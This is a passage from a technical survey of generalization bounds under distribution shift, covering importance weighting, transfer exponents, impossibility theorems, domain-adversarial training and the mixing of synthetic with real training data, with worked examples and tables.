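$$R_T(h)-\hat R_{\hat w}(h)=\mathbb{E}_S\big[(w-\hat w)\,\ell\big]+\Big(\mathbb{E}_S[\hat w\,\ell]-\hat R_{\hat w}(h)\Big).$$

The second part is sampling noise, which more source data reduce. The first is a bias that stays the same however many source examples carry the wrong weights. For a loss between 0 and 1, Enabe and Provasi bound its size in two ways:

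$$\mathbb{E}_S|w-\hat w|\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_S(w-\hat w)^2}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_S\ell^2}.$$

If $\hat w$ also averages 1 under $S$, its overestimates and underestimates of $w$ balance, so half of the first bound is enough. Half of $\mathbb{E}_S|w-\hat w|$ is the total variation distance between $T$ and the distribution obtained by weighting $S$ by $\hat w$. With no weighting, $\hat w=1$ everywhere and the bias bound is the total variation distance between $S$ and $T$. The additive bound therefore corresponds to using no information about the ratio.

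Suppose an estimate puts the target shares of work mail, newsletters and personal mail at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 instead of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The weighted risk of the filter then tends to 0.075, which is 0.019 below its true target risk. The halved first bound allows a bias of up to 0.1, and the second allows up to 0.065. The second bound is tighter because the filter is seldom wrong on $S$.

Enabe and Provasi train a neural network to estimate the ratio. They require its output to average 1 under $S$, can also require it to reproduce chosen target averages, and penalize a large second moment to limit the noise. They combine the estimated ratio with a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to the average risk over a probability distribution on models instead of the risk of one model. In their tests, the weighted method had a lower target error than ordinary training and older ratio estimators. Their guarantee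 for a fixed sample size failed once, on real data. Whether it held on a given data split correlated with how far the labels had shifted, as expected for weights that assume covariate shift.

Liu and Guo study a different assumption, called target shift, in which the shares of the labels change while the inputs that go with each label do not. A disease may be more common at one hospital than another, for instance, yet cause the same symptoms. The ratio then depends only on the label. Even without target labels it leaves a trace in the inputs, because the input ratio at $x$ is the average of the label ratio over the source labels found at $x$:

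$$\frac{T(x)}{S(x)}=\mathbb{E}_S\!\left[\frac{T(y)}{S(y)}\,\Big|\,x\right].$$

Liu and Guo invert this relation for continuous labels, using labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. The error of their ratio estimate, measured in the norm of a kernel space, shrinks like $n^{-\iota/(2\iota+2)}$, where $\iota$ measures how smooth the ratio is. For $\iota=1$ this is $n^{-1/4}$. They prove that no method has a better rate under their assumptions. If the sample for estimating the ratio is large enough, the final regression converges as fast as it would without shift. Otherwise the error in the ratio dominates.

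### Transfer exponents

A density ratio can be large in places that don't matter to the learner. Transfer exponents summarize only the part of the shift that affects a given learning problem. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, introduced one for nearest-neighbour methods and other settings without a fixed hypothesis class. It compares how much probability $T$ and $S$ give to small balls around a point. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, define one for a hypothesis class. Let $\mathcal E_S(h)$ and $\mathcal E_T(h)$ be the amounts by which the risk of $h$ exceeds the lowest in $H$ under each distribution. Then $\rho$ is a transfer exponent if some constant $C$ satisfies

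$$\mathcal E_T(h)^\rho\le C\,\mathcal E_S(h)\qquad\text{for every }h\text{ in }H.$$

The smallest such $\rho$ is the most informative. An exponent of 1 means that excess target risk is at most a constant times excess source risk, as it is when the density ratio is capped. An exponent of 2 means that excess target risk can be as large as a constant times the square root of excess source risk.

In the example with source density $2x$ and a uniform target, $\rho$ depends on where the true cut is. Let $H$ be the threshold models. If the true cut is at 0, a model that cuts at $t$ has source risk $t^2$ and target risk $t$, so $\rho=2$. If the true cut is at 0.5, source data are plentiful around it and the target risk is at most twice the source risk, so $\rho=1$. The density ratio is the same in both cases. It is unbounded and has an infinite second moment.

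Swapping the source and target distributions can also change the exponent. In this example, if they are swapped and the true cut is at 0, the exponent is 1/2, so a source risk of 0.01 means a target risk of 0.0001. Hanneke and Kpotufe call exponents below 1 super-transfer, since source examples are worth more than target examples. They observe that a symmetric distance, such as the Wasserstein distance or the MMD, cannot express this asymmetry.

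An exponent can also exist when the source distribution does not cover the target. In one of their examples, source and target inputs lie on two spheres of different sizes with the same centre, so no input occurs under both distributions. $H$ consists of linear classifiers whose boundary passes through that centre. Each classifier splits the two spheres in the same proportions, so $\rho=1$ with $C=1$.

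Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that the exponent sets the limit of what any method can learn from $n_S$ labelled source and $n_T$ labelled target examples. For a class of VC dimension $d\ge9$ and any method, some pair of distributions with exponent $\rho\ge1$ leaves an excess target risk of at least a constant times

$$\min\left\{\left(\frac{d}{n_S}\right)^{1/((2-\beta_S)\rho)},\ \left(\frac{d}{n_T}\right)^{1/(2-\beta_T)}\right\}.$$

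The numbers $\beta_S$ and $\beta_T$ lie between 0 and 1 and are higher when label noise does less harm. With both close to 1, $\rho=2$ and $d=10$, either a million source examples or about 3,200 target examples give about 0.003.

Because this formula takes a minimum, training on one of the two samples and ignoring the other already achieves the best rate, up to constants. It is hard to know which sample to use. Choosing by the error on held-out target data adds an error of order $1/\sqrt{n_T}$, which may be far larger than the error achievable with the source sample. Hanneke and Kpotufe instead minimize target error among the models with low source error, which achieves the best rate even when $\rho$ is unknown. Their analysis assumes that the best source model is also a best model for the target. If it isn't, its excess target risk is an additional, unavoidable error.

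For nearest-neighbour methods, *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that the ball-based exponent is infinite when the target has heavier tails than the source. It proposes an exponent that compares how fast the tails decay, and a method that varies the number of neighbours between test points.

### Letting the gap depend on the source risk

The additive bound is loose at low source risk and the cap is loose at high source risk. A single inequality contains both. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then $w\ell\le\lambda\ell+(w-\lambda)_+$ at every input and for every $\lambda\ge0$. Averaging under $S$ gives

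$$R_T(h)\le\lambda\,R_S(h)+\mathbb{E}_S[(w-\lambda)_+].$$

With $\lambda=1$, the last term is the total variation distance, which gives the additive bound. With $\lambda=B$, the last term vanishes and only the cap remains. Other values of $\lambda$ give lines in between, and we may use whichever line is lowest at our source risk.

Kulynych and Asoodeh show that the lowest line at each point gives the best bound possible for all functions with values between 0 and 1. They define the integral probability boundary of a function class $\mathcal F$ as

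$$g(\alpha)=\sup\{\mathbb{E}_Tf:\ f\in\mathcal F,\ \mathbb{E}_Sf\le\alpha\},$$

so that $R_T(h)\le g(R_S(h))$ whenever the loss of $h$ belongs to $\mathcal F$. A function-class discrepancy is a single number. The boundary is a curve, and the largest value of $g(\alpha)-\alpha$ gives the discrepancy back, at least for gaps in the direction of higher target risk.

For all functions between 0 and 1, finding $g(\alpha)$ means spending a budget of source error where it does most damage under $T$. Each unit of source error at $x$ causes $w(x)$ units of target error, so the worst function $\varphi$ is 1 where the ratio is above some threshold $\tau$ and 0 where it is below. At the threshold itself it takes whatever value uses up the budget exactly. To check that nothing does worse, take any other $f$ within the budget. At every input $(w-\tau)(\varphi-f)\ge0$, because the two factors never have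 opposite signs. Averaging under $S$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_T\varphi-\mathbb{E}_Tf\ge\tau\,(\mathbb{E}_S\varphi-\mathbb{E}_Sf)\ge0.$$

This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, with $\varphi$ as a test that labels an input "target" when the density ratio is high. Its false-positive rate $\alpha$ is the probability that it labels a source input "target", and its true-positive rate $g(\alpha)$ is the same probability for a target input. The boundary is therefore the ROC curve of the likelihood-ratio test, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. In the example with source density $2x$, the curve is $g(\alpha)=\sqrt\alpha$, and the threshold models with a true cut at 0 lie on it.

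### The three-group example

Kulynych and Asoodeh work out the boundary for three groups with source shares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and target shares 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the numbers behind the mail example. The error rate within each group is unknown but the same under both distributions. The worst case fills the third group, which has the highest ratio, with errors first, then the second, then the first, so

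$$g(\alpha)=\begin{cases}4\alpha&\text{for }\alpha\le0.1,\\ 0.4+(\alpha-0.1)&\text{for }0.1\le\alpha\le0.3,\\ 0.6+\tfrac47(\alpha-0.3)&\text{for }\alpha\ge0.3.\end{cases}$$

The next table compares it with the other bounds on target error, writing 1 wherever a formula gives more than 1.

| Source error | Boundary | Cap, $4\alpha$ | Second moment, $1.42\sqrt\alpha$ | Additive, $\alpha+0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
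| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

At a source error of 0.05, the boundary allows a target error of up to 0.20, while the additive bound allows up to 0.35. The two agree only for source errors between 0.1 and 0.3, where the target error can exceed the source error by 0.3. Applying the same reasoning to correct answers gives a lower limit of $1-g(1-\alpha)$ on the target error, so a source error of 0.05 implies a target error of at least 0.029.

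### Calculating and estimating the boundary

Sometimes the ratio is known exactly. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a language model writes $N$ answers and a reward function picks the one with the highest score. Let $S$ be the distribution of single answers and $T$ that of the chosen ones. The ratio is at most $N$, and Kulynych and Asoodeh derive

$$R_T\le1-(1-R_S)^N$$

for the rate of any fault in the answers. The intuition is simple, since the chosen answer can have a fault only if at least one of the $N$ answers has it. With $N=10$ and a fault rate of 0.01, the rate after selection is at most 0.096. A standard additive bound calculated from the KL divergence gives about 0.85.

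If the probabilities under both distributions are known, as they are for two language models, the whole curve can be estimated from samples of $S$ by sorting them by ratio and adding up the ratios from largest to smallest. Kulynych and Asoodeh prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error at every point of the curve is at most $\sqrt2\,B\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/n}$. For $B=4$ and 95% confidence, this limit is 0.34 with 1,000 samples, which is more than the additive gap of 0.3, and 0.034 with 100,000. If the probabilities are not known, they search a chosen function class for the largest value of $\mathbb{E}_Tf-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Sf$ at several values of $\lambda$, and each $\lambda$ gives one line. The search must come close to the true maximum, because an underestimate can make the bound invalid.

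### Why Lipschitz classes gain nothing

For the class of all functions with Lipschitz constant at most $L$, the boundary is the straight line $\alpha+L\,W_1(S,T)$, which is the transport bound again. If $f$ has the largest gap between target and source average in this class, then $f-\mathbb{E}_Sf+\alpha$ has the same gap and source average $\alpha$. It is still in the class because adding a constant doesn't change a function's Lipschitz constant. Knowing the source average therefore doesn't reduce the largest possible gap. The argument fails for functions between 0 and 1, since a shift could push them out of that range, and for functions of bounded norm in a kernel space, since a shift can increase the norm.

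Kulynych and Asoodeh conclude that boundaries do not improve bounds based on the Wasserstein distance. That holds for the full Lipschitz class, but the shifted functions in that class may be negative, and losses never are. Let $S$ be uniform from 0 to 1 and $T$ uniform from 0.5 to 1, so that $W_1=0.25$. For a loss with Lipschitz constant 1 and source risk 0, the transport bound on the target risk is 0.25. But a continuous loss that is never negative and averages 0 under $S$ must be 0 on the whole interval, so the target risk is 0. The cap on the density ratio, which is 2 here, also gives a target risk of 0.

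## Counterexamples and impossibility theorems

A bound guarantees a low target risk whenever its assumptions hold. A counterexample satisfies only some of those assumptions and has a high target risk, which proves that the others can't simply be dropped. One bad case is enough to refute a claim about all cases, so a counterexample doesn't show that failure is common.

### A model that reads parity

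In the even-and-odd example, the parity model is right on even multiples and wrong on odd ones. Its source risk is 0 and its target risk is 1, although the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.001. With a million grid points instead of a thousand, the distance falls to 0.000001 and both risks stay the same. A small source risk and a small Wasserstein distance therefore give no guarantee about target risk when the class of models is unrestricted. The transport bound still holds only because the model's Lipschitz constant grows as the grid gets finer.

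The same example shows how unrepresentative a worst case can be. If $H$ contains every function on the thousand points, then $2^{500}$ models have source risk 0, one for each way of labelling the odd multiples, and source data can't distinguish between them. Exactly one is wrong on every odd multiple. Most have a target risk close to 0.5, and fewer than one in 100,000 exceed 0.6. A training method that tends to give neighbouring inputs the same label would do much better than a random draw from these models.

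### Which pairs of assumptions are enough

A cleverer algorithm might avoid the parity model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and colleagues construct problems on which every algorithm fails. The learner receives a labelled sample from $S$ and an unlabelled sample from $T$, both as large as it likes, and may use them in any way. It succeeds if its target risk is close to the lowest in $H$. They consider three assumptions, two at a time:

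| Assumptions | Enough for success? |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift and small divergence | No |
| Covariate shift and small joint error | No |
| Small divergence and small joint error | Yes |

The positive case follows from the classical bound. A model that minimizes source risk has source risk at most $\lambda$, so its target risk is at most $\tfrac12d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+2\lambda$, plus a sampling term. Ordinary training on the source is therefore enough in this case, without assuming covariate shift.

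The construction for covariate shift and small divergence again uses the even and odd multiples, with threshold models as $H$. Every even multiple has label 0. The odd multiples all have label 0 in one possible target and label 1 in the other. As before, covariate shift holds trivially and half the divergence is 0.002.

The labelled source sample and the unlabelled target sample have the same distribution whichever target is the real one, so they carry no information about which it is. Let $h$ be the output of any learning algorithm given these samples. On each odd multiple, $h$ is wrong for exactly one of the two targets, so its two target risks add up to 1 and at least one of them is at least 1/2. This is true for every pair of samples, however large, so for at least one of the targets the algorithm has a risk of at least 1/2 on at least half of all draws.

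Knowing that the joint error $\lambda$ is small would determine the labels of the odd multiples. If they have label 0, the model that always predicts 0 is right everywhere, so $\lambda=0$. If they have label 1, the source and target errors of every threshold model sum to at least 1, so $\lambda=1$.

The construction for covariate shift and small joint error puts the ambiguity where $S$ has little probability. Let $S$ be uniform from 0 to 1, with label 1 below 0.97, label 0 from 0.97 to 0.99, and label 1 above 0.99. Let $T$ lie entirely above 0.99, on points that alternate with those of $S$. The target labels may again be all 1 or all 0. If they are all 1, the model that always predicts 1 has source risk 0.02 and target risk 0. If they are all 0, the model that predicts 1 below 0.97 and 0 above it has source risk 0.01 and target risk 0. The joint error is therefore at most 0.02 in both cases,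 but the learner still can't tell the two cases apart. The problem is that the divergence is large, since the interval above 0.99 has probability 0.01 under $S$ and 1 under $T$.

### Weighting under the wrong assumption

A small change to this construction shows how importance weighting can change which model is selected. Let $S$ and $T$ now be uniform on their intervals, so that $S$ covers $T$ with a density ratio of 100. Ordinary training selects the cut at 0.97, which has the lowest source risk. Weighted training uses only source examples above 0.99, where the label is 1, and selects the model that always predicts 1.

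If the target labels are also 1, covariate shift holds, weighted training has target risk 0, and ordinary training has target risk 1. If the target labels are 0, the two risks are swapped. Ben-David and colleagues use this pair to warn that weighting can make training succeed on one problem and fail on another, even when the available data are the same for both.

Unlabelled target data can still be necessary. Redko and colleagues describe an example with three points on a line, where the outer two have label 1 and the middle one has label 0. The source distribution $S$ gives each point probability one third, while the target distribution $T$ is split evenly between the middle point and one of the outer points. A linear classifier can fit either possible target but not all three points, so the learner needs to know which outer point $T$ includes. A few unlabelled target inputs reveal this,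 but labelled source data cannot, however much is available.

Even when $S$ covers $T$ with a small density ratio, realistic sample sizes may not be enough. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012), prove that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. For example, suppose half of all inputs have label 1 and half have label 0, in no discernible pattern. $S$ is uniform over all inputs, and $T$ is uniform over one of the halves, so the density ratio is at most 2. $H$ contains only the two constant models, one of which is perfect on $T$.

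A single labelled target example would identify the right model. Without one, the learner has to find an input that occurs in both samples. According to the version of the theorem in the survey by Redko and colleagues, a learner that is to have error at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ needs at least

$$\sqrt{\big(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta)\big)\,|X|}$$

source and target examples in total, where $|X|$ is the number of possible inputs. For a trillion inputs and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, that is about 775,000. Ben-David and Urner also have better news, which is that in some settings most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs. The labelled sample then need only be as large as in ordinary learning.

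### Matching learned features

Classical bounds motivate domain-adversarial training, a way to train neural networks for a target without labels. A feature map $g$ turns each input into a feature vector, and a classifier $h$ predicts the label from that vector. Another network, the discriminator, predicts whether the vector came from $S$ or $T$. Training adjusts $g$ to make the classifier accurate on source labels and the discriminator inaccurate. This reduces the source risk and the divergence between the two feature distributions, which are the first two terms of the bound. The training objective does not include the third term, $\lambda$.

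Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show how badly matching the source and target feature distributions can fail. Let the source $S$ be uniform from −1 to 0, with label 1 above −1/2, and let the target $T$ be uniform from 1 to 2, with label 1 below 3/2. The model that predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is correct on both distributions. Let $g$ add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both feature distributions are then uniform from 0 to 1, so no discriminator can separate them.

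But the labels have come apart. A feature above 1/2 has label 1 if it came from $S$ and label 0 if it came from $T$, and below 1/2 it is the other way round. Every classifier is therefore wrong for exactly one of the two distributions at each feature value, so

$$R_S(h\circ g)+R_T(h\circ g)=1.$$

A classifier that fits the source perfectly misclassifies the whole target. The classical bound still holds because the feature map has raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. The map also breaks the covariate shift assumption, which held for the original inputs.

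The labels would have agreed everywhere if $g$ still added 1 to source inputs but sent each target input $x$ to $2-x$, and the feature distributions would have matched just as well. Both maps minimise the training objective, so choosing the right one requires target labels or a prior preference among maps. One labelled target example would be enough to decide between these two.

Zhao and colleagues propose an upper bound that replaces $\lambda$ with the average disagreement between the two labelling rules. The bound correctly implies that matching features is not enough, but as stated it can fail when $H$ does not contain the labelling rules, for the same reason as the earlier loss-class decomposition with a labelling term.

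### When label frequencies differ

The construction depends on an unlucky choice of feature map, but if label frequencies differ between $S$ and $T$, any classifier that uses a feature map matching the distributions must make errors on at least one of them.

Suppose half of all messages are spam under $S$ and 90% are under $T$. If the feature distributions are identical, any classifier marks the same share $p$ of messages as spam under both. Its source risk is at least $|p-0.5|$ and its target risk is at least $|p-0.9|$, so the two risks add up to at least 0.4. A classifier with no source errors therefore misclassifies at least 40% of target messages.

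Zhao and colleagues prove a version that also covers features that match imperfectly. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the average KL divergence of two distributions from their even mixture, with logarithms to base 2. Let $d_Y$ be this distance between the label distributions and $d_Z$ the distance between the feature distributions. If $d_Y\ge d_Z$, then

$$R_S(h\circ g)+R_T(h\circ g)\ge\tfrac12(d_Y-d_Z)^2.$$

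The proof applies the triangle inequality along a path from the true source labels to the predicted source labels, then to the predicted target labels, and then to the true target labels. The first and last steps are at most $\sqrt{R_S}$ and $\sqrt{R_T}$, where $R_S$ and $R_T$ are the source and target risks. The middle step is at most $d_Z$, since predictions depend only on features. Hence $d_Y\le d_Z+\sqrt{R_S}+\sqrt{R_T}$, and squaring gives the theorem.

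For the two spam rates and perfectly matched features, this lower bound is 0.073, well below the 0.4 from comparing frequencies directly. It can also give no indication of a failure. In the construction with intervals, labels 0 and 1 are equally common under both distributions, so the lower bound is 0 even though the true sum is 1. The theorem still applies when the source and target have separate feature maps, as they do in some methods.

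Zhao and colleagues ran domain-adversarial training on four source-target pairs drawn from three collections of digit images, MNIST, USPS and SVHN. Target accuracy rose sharply in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept rising. Digit frequencies differ across the three collections, so the theorem gives reason to expect this decline. However, the decline is weak evidence that the differing frequencies caused it, because a feature map that matches one digit with another would also lower target accuracy, even if the frequencies were equal.

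### Support instead of equal distributions

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), by Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, argues that requiring equal feature distributions is too strict when source and target already overlap. Ordinary training on the source can then outperform methods that impose this requirement.

Matching feature distributions can increase target risk, even with only two inputs. Suppose one input has label 0 and the other label 1, and they are equally common under $S$ but have probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 under $T$. A model with no source errors has no target errors either, because $S$ covers $T$. A deterministic feature map can match the distributions only by sending both inputs to the same feature, so no classifier using that feature can distinguish the labels, and the target risk is at least 0.1. Transfer here required coverage, which means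 only that every feature that occurs under $T$ also occurs under $S$.

If the feature map is not invertible, it is also not sufficient for the source features to cover the target features. In the interval construction, the source input −0.8 and the target input 1.2 both map to the feature 0.2, but their labels are 0 and 1. The source features seem to cover the target only because the map discarded the information that separated these inputs. The three researchers treat the resulting error as a separate term, which nobody can observe without target labels.

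### What follows for domain-adversarial training

These results mean that a low source error and a discriminator that cannot distinguish the domains are no evidence of a low target error. Longer training can increase the target error even as the source error falls and the discriminator becomes less accurate, so some labelled target data are needed to decide when to stop. The results don't prove that domain-adversarial training usually fails, and in the digit experiments it helped at first.

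*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) accepts the lower bound and calls plain invariance fundamentally flawed when label frequencies differ. It proposes matching the features within each label instead, so that spam from $S$ resembles spam from $T$ and legitimate mail resembles legitimate mail, while the frequencies of the two can still differ. When the features match within each label, a classifier's error rate on any given label is the same in both distributions. If it makes no source errors, it makes no target errors on any label that also occurs in the source.

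In the interval construction, the condition excludes the harmful map, which puts features with label 1 above 1/2 for the source and below 1/2 for the target, and allows the reflected map. But checking the condition requires target labels. If a method uses its own predictions in their place, the condition can appear to hold when the predictions are wrong. For example, if a classifier swaps the two labels on the target, the features will appear to match within each label.

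### Regions the source does not reach

A generator of synthetic training data may never produce some kinds of real input. Odunlami and colleagues assume covariate shift and divide the target into a region that the source distribution $S$ covers and a region $U$ to which $S$ gives probability 0. Suppose a classifier makes the best possible prediction outside $U$ and the opposite of the best prediction inside it. Its predictions inside $U$ don't affect its source error, which is therefore the lowest possible, but inside $U$ it is wrong as often as any classifier can be.

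The model class need not contain exactly this classifier. In Theorem 4, Odunlami and colleagues assume that some model in the class disagrees with it with probability at most $\varepsilon$ under $S$ and under $T$. That model's source error is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and the target probability of its errors inside $U$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the worst. This follows because changing predictions on a set of probability at most $\varepsilon$ changes an error by at most $\varepsilon$.

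Suppose the generator never produces 5% of the kinds of mail found in real use, weighted by frequency, and the labels are so noisy that even the best classifier gets a tenth of this mail wrong. This mail adds 0.005 to the best classifier's target error and 0.045 to the adversarial classifier's, but synthetic data can't distinguish the two. The extra error can't exceed the share of real mail that the generator misses.

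If $S$ covers none of $T$, Corollary 5 gives a target error of at least $1-e^*-\varepsilon$, where $e^*$ is the lowest possible target error. Without label noise, this bound is $1-\varepsilon$, and the parity model is the case with $\varepsilon=0$. A more expressive model class can come closer to the adversarial classifier, so its worst case is worse. Odunlami and colleagues point out that the theorem proves only that such a model exists. The model that training produces, among those with low synthetic error, depends on the architecture, the initialization and the optimization algorithm.

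They also tested ordinary training as coverage disappears. Starting from identical distributions on a disk, they moved the synthetic disk away in small steps. When they moved it across the boundary between the classes, one class vanished from the training data and the error jumped from near its minimum to near chance. At a shift of 0.225, the best runs still had the lowest possible error, while the worst were at chance. When they moved it along the boundary, both classes stayed in the training data, and the median error remained well below chance even with no overlap left. The error therefore depended on both the size of the gap in coverage and its position relative to the class boundary.

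### How Lipschitz models restore a guarantee

The adversarial classifier has to reverse its predictions between source inputs and nearby target inputs. A limit on its Lipschitz constant makes that impossible if the inputs are close enough.

Let the sign of a score $s(x)$ decide the prediction, and let $s^*(x)$ be the true log-odds of label 1, whose sign gives the best prediction. Suppose these functions have Lipschitz constants $L_s$ and $L^*$. Around each source input $x$ where the two signs agree, draw a ball of radius

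$$r(x)=\min\left\{\frac{|s(x)|}{L_s},\ \frac{|s^*(x)|}{L^*}\right\}.$$

Neither function can reach zero inside this ball, so both keep their signs and the model still makes the best prediction. It follows that the model's target error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most the probability that a target input lies outside all the balls (Odunlami and colleagues, Theorem 7). The theorem requires some label noise everywhere, which keeps the log-odds finite, but it does not require coverage.

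In the even-and-odd example, if the score and the log-odds are both proportional to $0.5-x$, the ball around each even multiple has radius equal to that multiple's distance from 0.5. Every odd multiple then lies inside some ball, and the model's target error is the lowest possible. A parity model whose score alternates between 1 and −1 has a Lipschitz constant of 2,000, so its balls have radius at most 0.0005. They reach no odd multiple, and the bound takes its trivial value of 1.

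Unlike the transport bound, this guarantee allows a larger ball for source inputs that the model and the true rule decide more clearly, meaning those with scores and log-odds further from zero. But $L_s$ is the steepest slope of the score anywhere, so one abrupt change in the model can shrink every ball. The guarantee also depends on $L^*$, which nobody knows for real images.

### A classifier built to fail on photographs

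Odunlami and colleagues then tested whether these worst cases exist for modern image generators. They used 1,300 photographs from each of eight categories, four of big cats and four of bears, in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A vision-language model captioned every photograph, and the researchers used the captions as prompts for four generators. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each produced counterparts of all 10,400 photographs, and HunyuanImage 3.0 produced 1,000, for a total of 32,200 images.

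Two distributions have no overlap exactly when some classifier can separate them perfectly. A classifier based on V-JEPA, a vision network whose training data did not include ImageNet, separated real from generated images almost perfectly for these generators. An accuracy of 99% on equal numbers of each would show that the total variation distance is at least 0.98, but $S$ could still cover $T$ with a very large density ratio. The classifier might also rely on details such as traces of image compression. A model that ignored those details could transfer well even if the distributions had no overlap.

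For the adversarial test, the researchers trained a classifier on correctly labeled generated images and real photographs with inverted labels. Its error rate was about 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. Anyone who selected models only by their error on generated images would have considered it excellent.

These two error rates limit how well the generated images can cover the real ones. Under covariate shift, if the density ratio is at most $B$, the real error is at most $B$ times the synthetic error, so $B$ would have to be nearly 200 or more. The loss-class discrepancy is also at least 0.98 for any class that contains that classifier. A bound that takes the worst case over such a class therefore guarantees almost nothing, however large the synthetic sample.

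Producing this classifier required real photographs with deliberately wrong labels, which no one training on synthetic data would supply. Odunlami and colleagues write that such a model would almost certainly never arise in a normal training run. Among the networks they trained on generated images in the usual way, those with lower error on synthetic images tended to have lower error on real ones. They attribute this to the inductive biases of neural networks, meaning the kinds of function that training tends to produce among those that fit the data, but leave open why those biases help so much.

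## Theorems on training with a mixture of data

Odunlami and colleagues built a classifier to fail on photographs. It misclassified 0.5% of generated images and 99.25% of photographs. If correctly labelled photographs had carried a tenth of the weight in its training loss, that loss would have been about 0.104 instead of 0.005, which would have counted against selecting this classifier.

Let $S$ now be the distribution of synthetic examples alone, and let $T$ be the real distribution, which also supplies some labelled training examples. If $\theta$ is the synthetic share, the training data follow the mixture $M=\theta S+(1-\theta)T$, and the risk of a model over the mixture is

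$$R_M(h)=\theta R_S(h)+(1-\theta)R_T(h).$$

Losses are never negative, so $R_T(h)\le R_M(h)/(1-\theta)$. The factor $1/(1-\theta)$ is the earlier cap on the density ratio $T(x)/M(x)$. Any amount of real data therefore restores coverage, even if the generator never produces anything like a real input. However, we don't observe $R_M$, and our estimate of the part that comes from real data is noisy when there are few real examples.

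### Bias and noise

Subtracting the mixture risk from the target risk gives

$$R_T(h)-R_M(h)=\theta\,\big(R_T(h)-R_S(h)\big)\le\theta D,$$

where $D$ is the discrepancy over the loss class. The bias is the synthetic share times the discrepancy. Without target labels, $\mathrm{disc}(S,T)+\lambda$ can stand in for $D$. If the real training examples also differ from the target, for instance because they come from another hospital, their share times their own discrepancy joins the bias.

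The noise depends on how the weight is spread over the examples. With $m_S$ synthetic and $m_T$ real examples, each synthetic example carries weight $\theta/m_S$ and each real one $(1-\theta)/m_T$. For a fixed model, Ben-David and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to show that

$$\Pr\big[|\hat R_M(h)-R_M(h)|\ge\varepsilon\big]\le2\exp\left(\frac{-2\varepsilon^2}{\theta^2/m_S+(1-\theta)^2/m_T}\right).$$

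The denominator is the sum of the squared weights. Covering every model in $H$ at once multiplies the typical deviation by a constant that grows roughly like the square root of the VC dimension. Calling the overall constant $c$, we get

$$R_T(h)\le\hat R_M(h)+c\sqrt{\frac{\theta^2}{m_S}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2}{m_T}}+\theta D.$$

Now let $\hat h$ minimize the weighted training loss, let $h_T$ be the best model in $H$ for the target, and let $\varepsilon$ be the noise term. Then

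$$\begin{aligned}
R_T(\hat h)&\le\hat R_M(\hat h)+\varepsilon+\theta D\\
&\le\hat R_M(h_T)+\varepsilon+\theta D\\
&\le R_T(h_T)+2\varepsilon+2\theta D.
\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because $\hat h$ has the lowest training loss, and the third applies both steps again to $h_T$. The result is Theorem 3 of Ben-David and colleagues, apart from constants and a term for estimating the divergence from unlabelled inputs. The best share minimizes $\varepsilon+\theta D$, which is the "bound" in the calculations below.

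### The best share when weights are free

Start with real data only and move a little weight to the synthetic data. The bias rises at the rate $D$ and the noise falls at the rate $c/\sqrt{m_T}$. The noise from the synthetic examples themselves depends on the square of their small weight, so at first it hardly matters. Synthetic data therefore lower the bound exactly when

$$D<\frac{c}{\sqrt{m_T}},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad m_T<\frac{c^2}{D^2}.$$

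With more real examples than this, the best synthetic share is zero, even if synthetic examples are free and unlimited. Below the cut-off, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\theta^*=\frac{m_S}{m_S+m_T}\left(1-\frac{D\,m_T}{\sqrt{c^2(m_S+m_T)-D^2m_Sm_T}}\right).$$

The first factor is the share of synthetic examples by count, which is the best choice when $D=0$. The second factor reduces it as $D$ grows.

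Below the cut-off for real data, $\theta^*$ is positive for any number of synthetic examples, although a small synthetic sample gets only a small weight. Ben-David and colleagues describe a second threshold, below which a synthetic sample might be too small to be worth using even when real data are few. Their own formula, which is equivalent to this one, has no such threshold.

### Pooling by count

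In practice people often put all the examples in one pile and weight each of them equally. The synthetic share is then $m_S/(m_S+m_T)$, and the bound becomes

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{m_S+m_T}}+\frac{m_S}{m_S+m_T}\,D.$$

Shidani and colleagues find that the best number of synthetic examples under this bound is either zero or as many as possible. To see why, let $x=\sqrt{m_T/(m_S+m_T)}$, which falls from 1 towards 0 as synthetic examples accumulate. The bound equals

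$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{m_T}}\,x+D\,(1-x^2).$$

As a function of $x$, the pooled bound is a parabola that opens downward, so it is lowest at one end of the range. It equals $c/\sqrt{m_T}$ with no synthetic data and approaches $D$ as the amount of synthetic data grows without limit. The cut-off is therefore the same as with free weights, but between the ends the pooled bound can be worse than at either end.

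Take $c=1$, 100 real examples and a discrepancy of 0.08. The cut-off is 156 real examples, so synthetic data can help.

| Synthetic examples | Share when pooled | Pooled bound | Best share | Bound at best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
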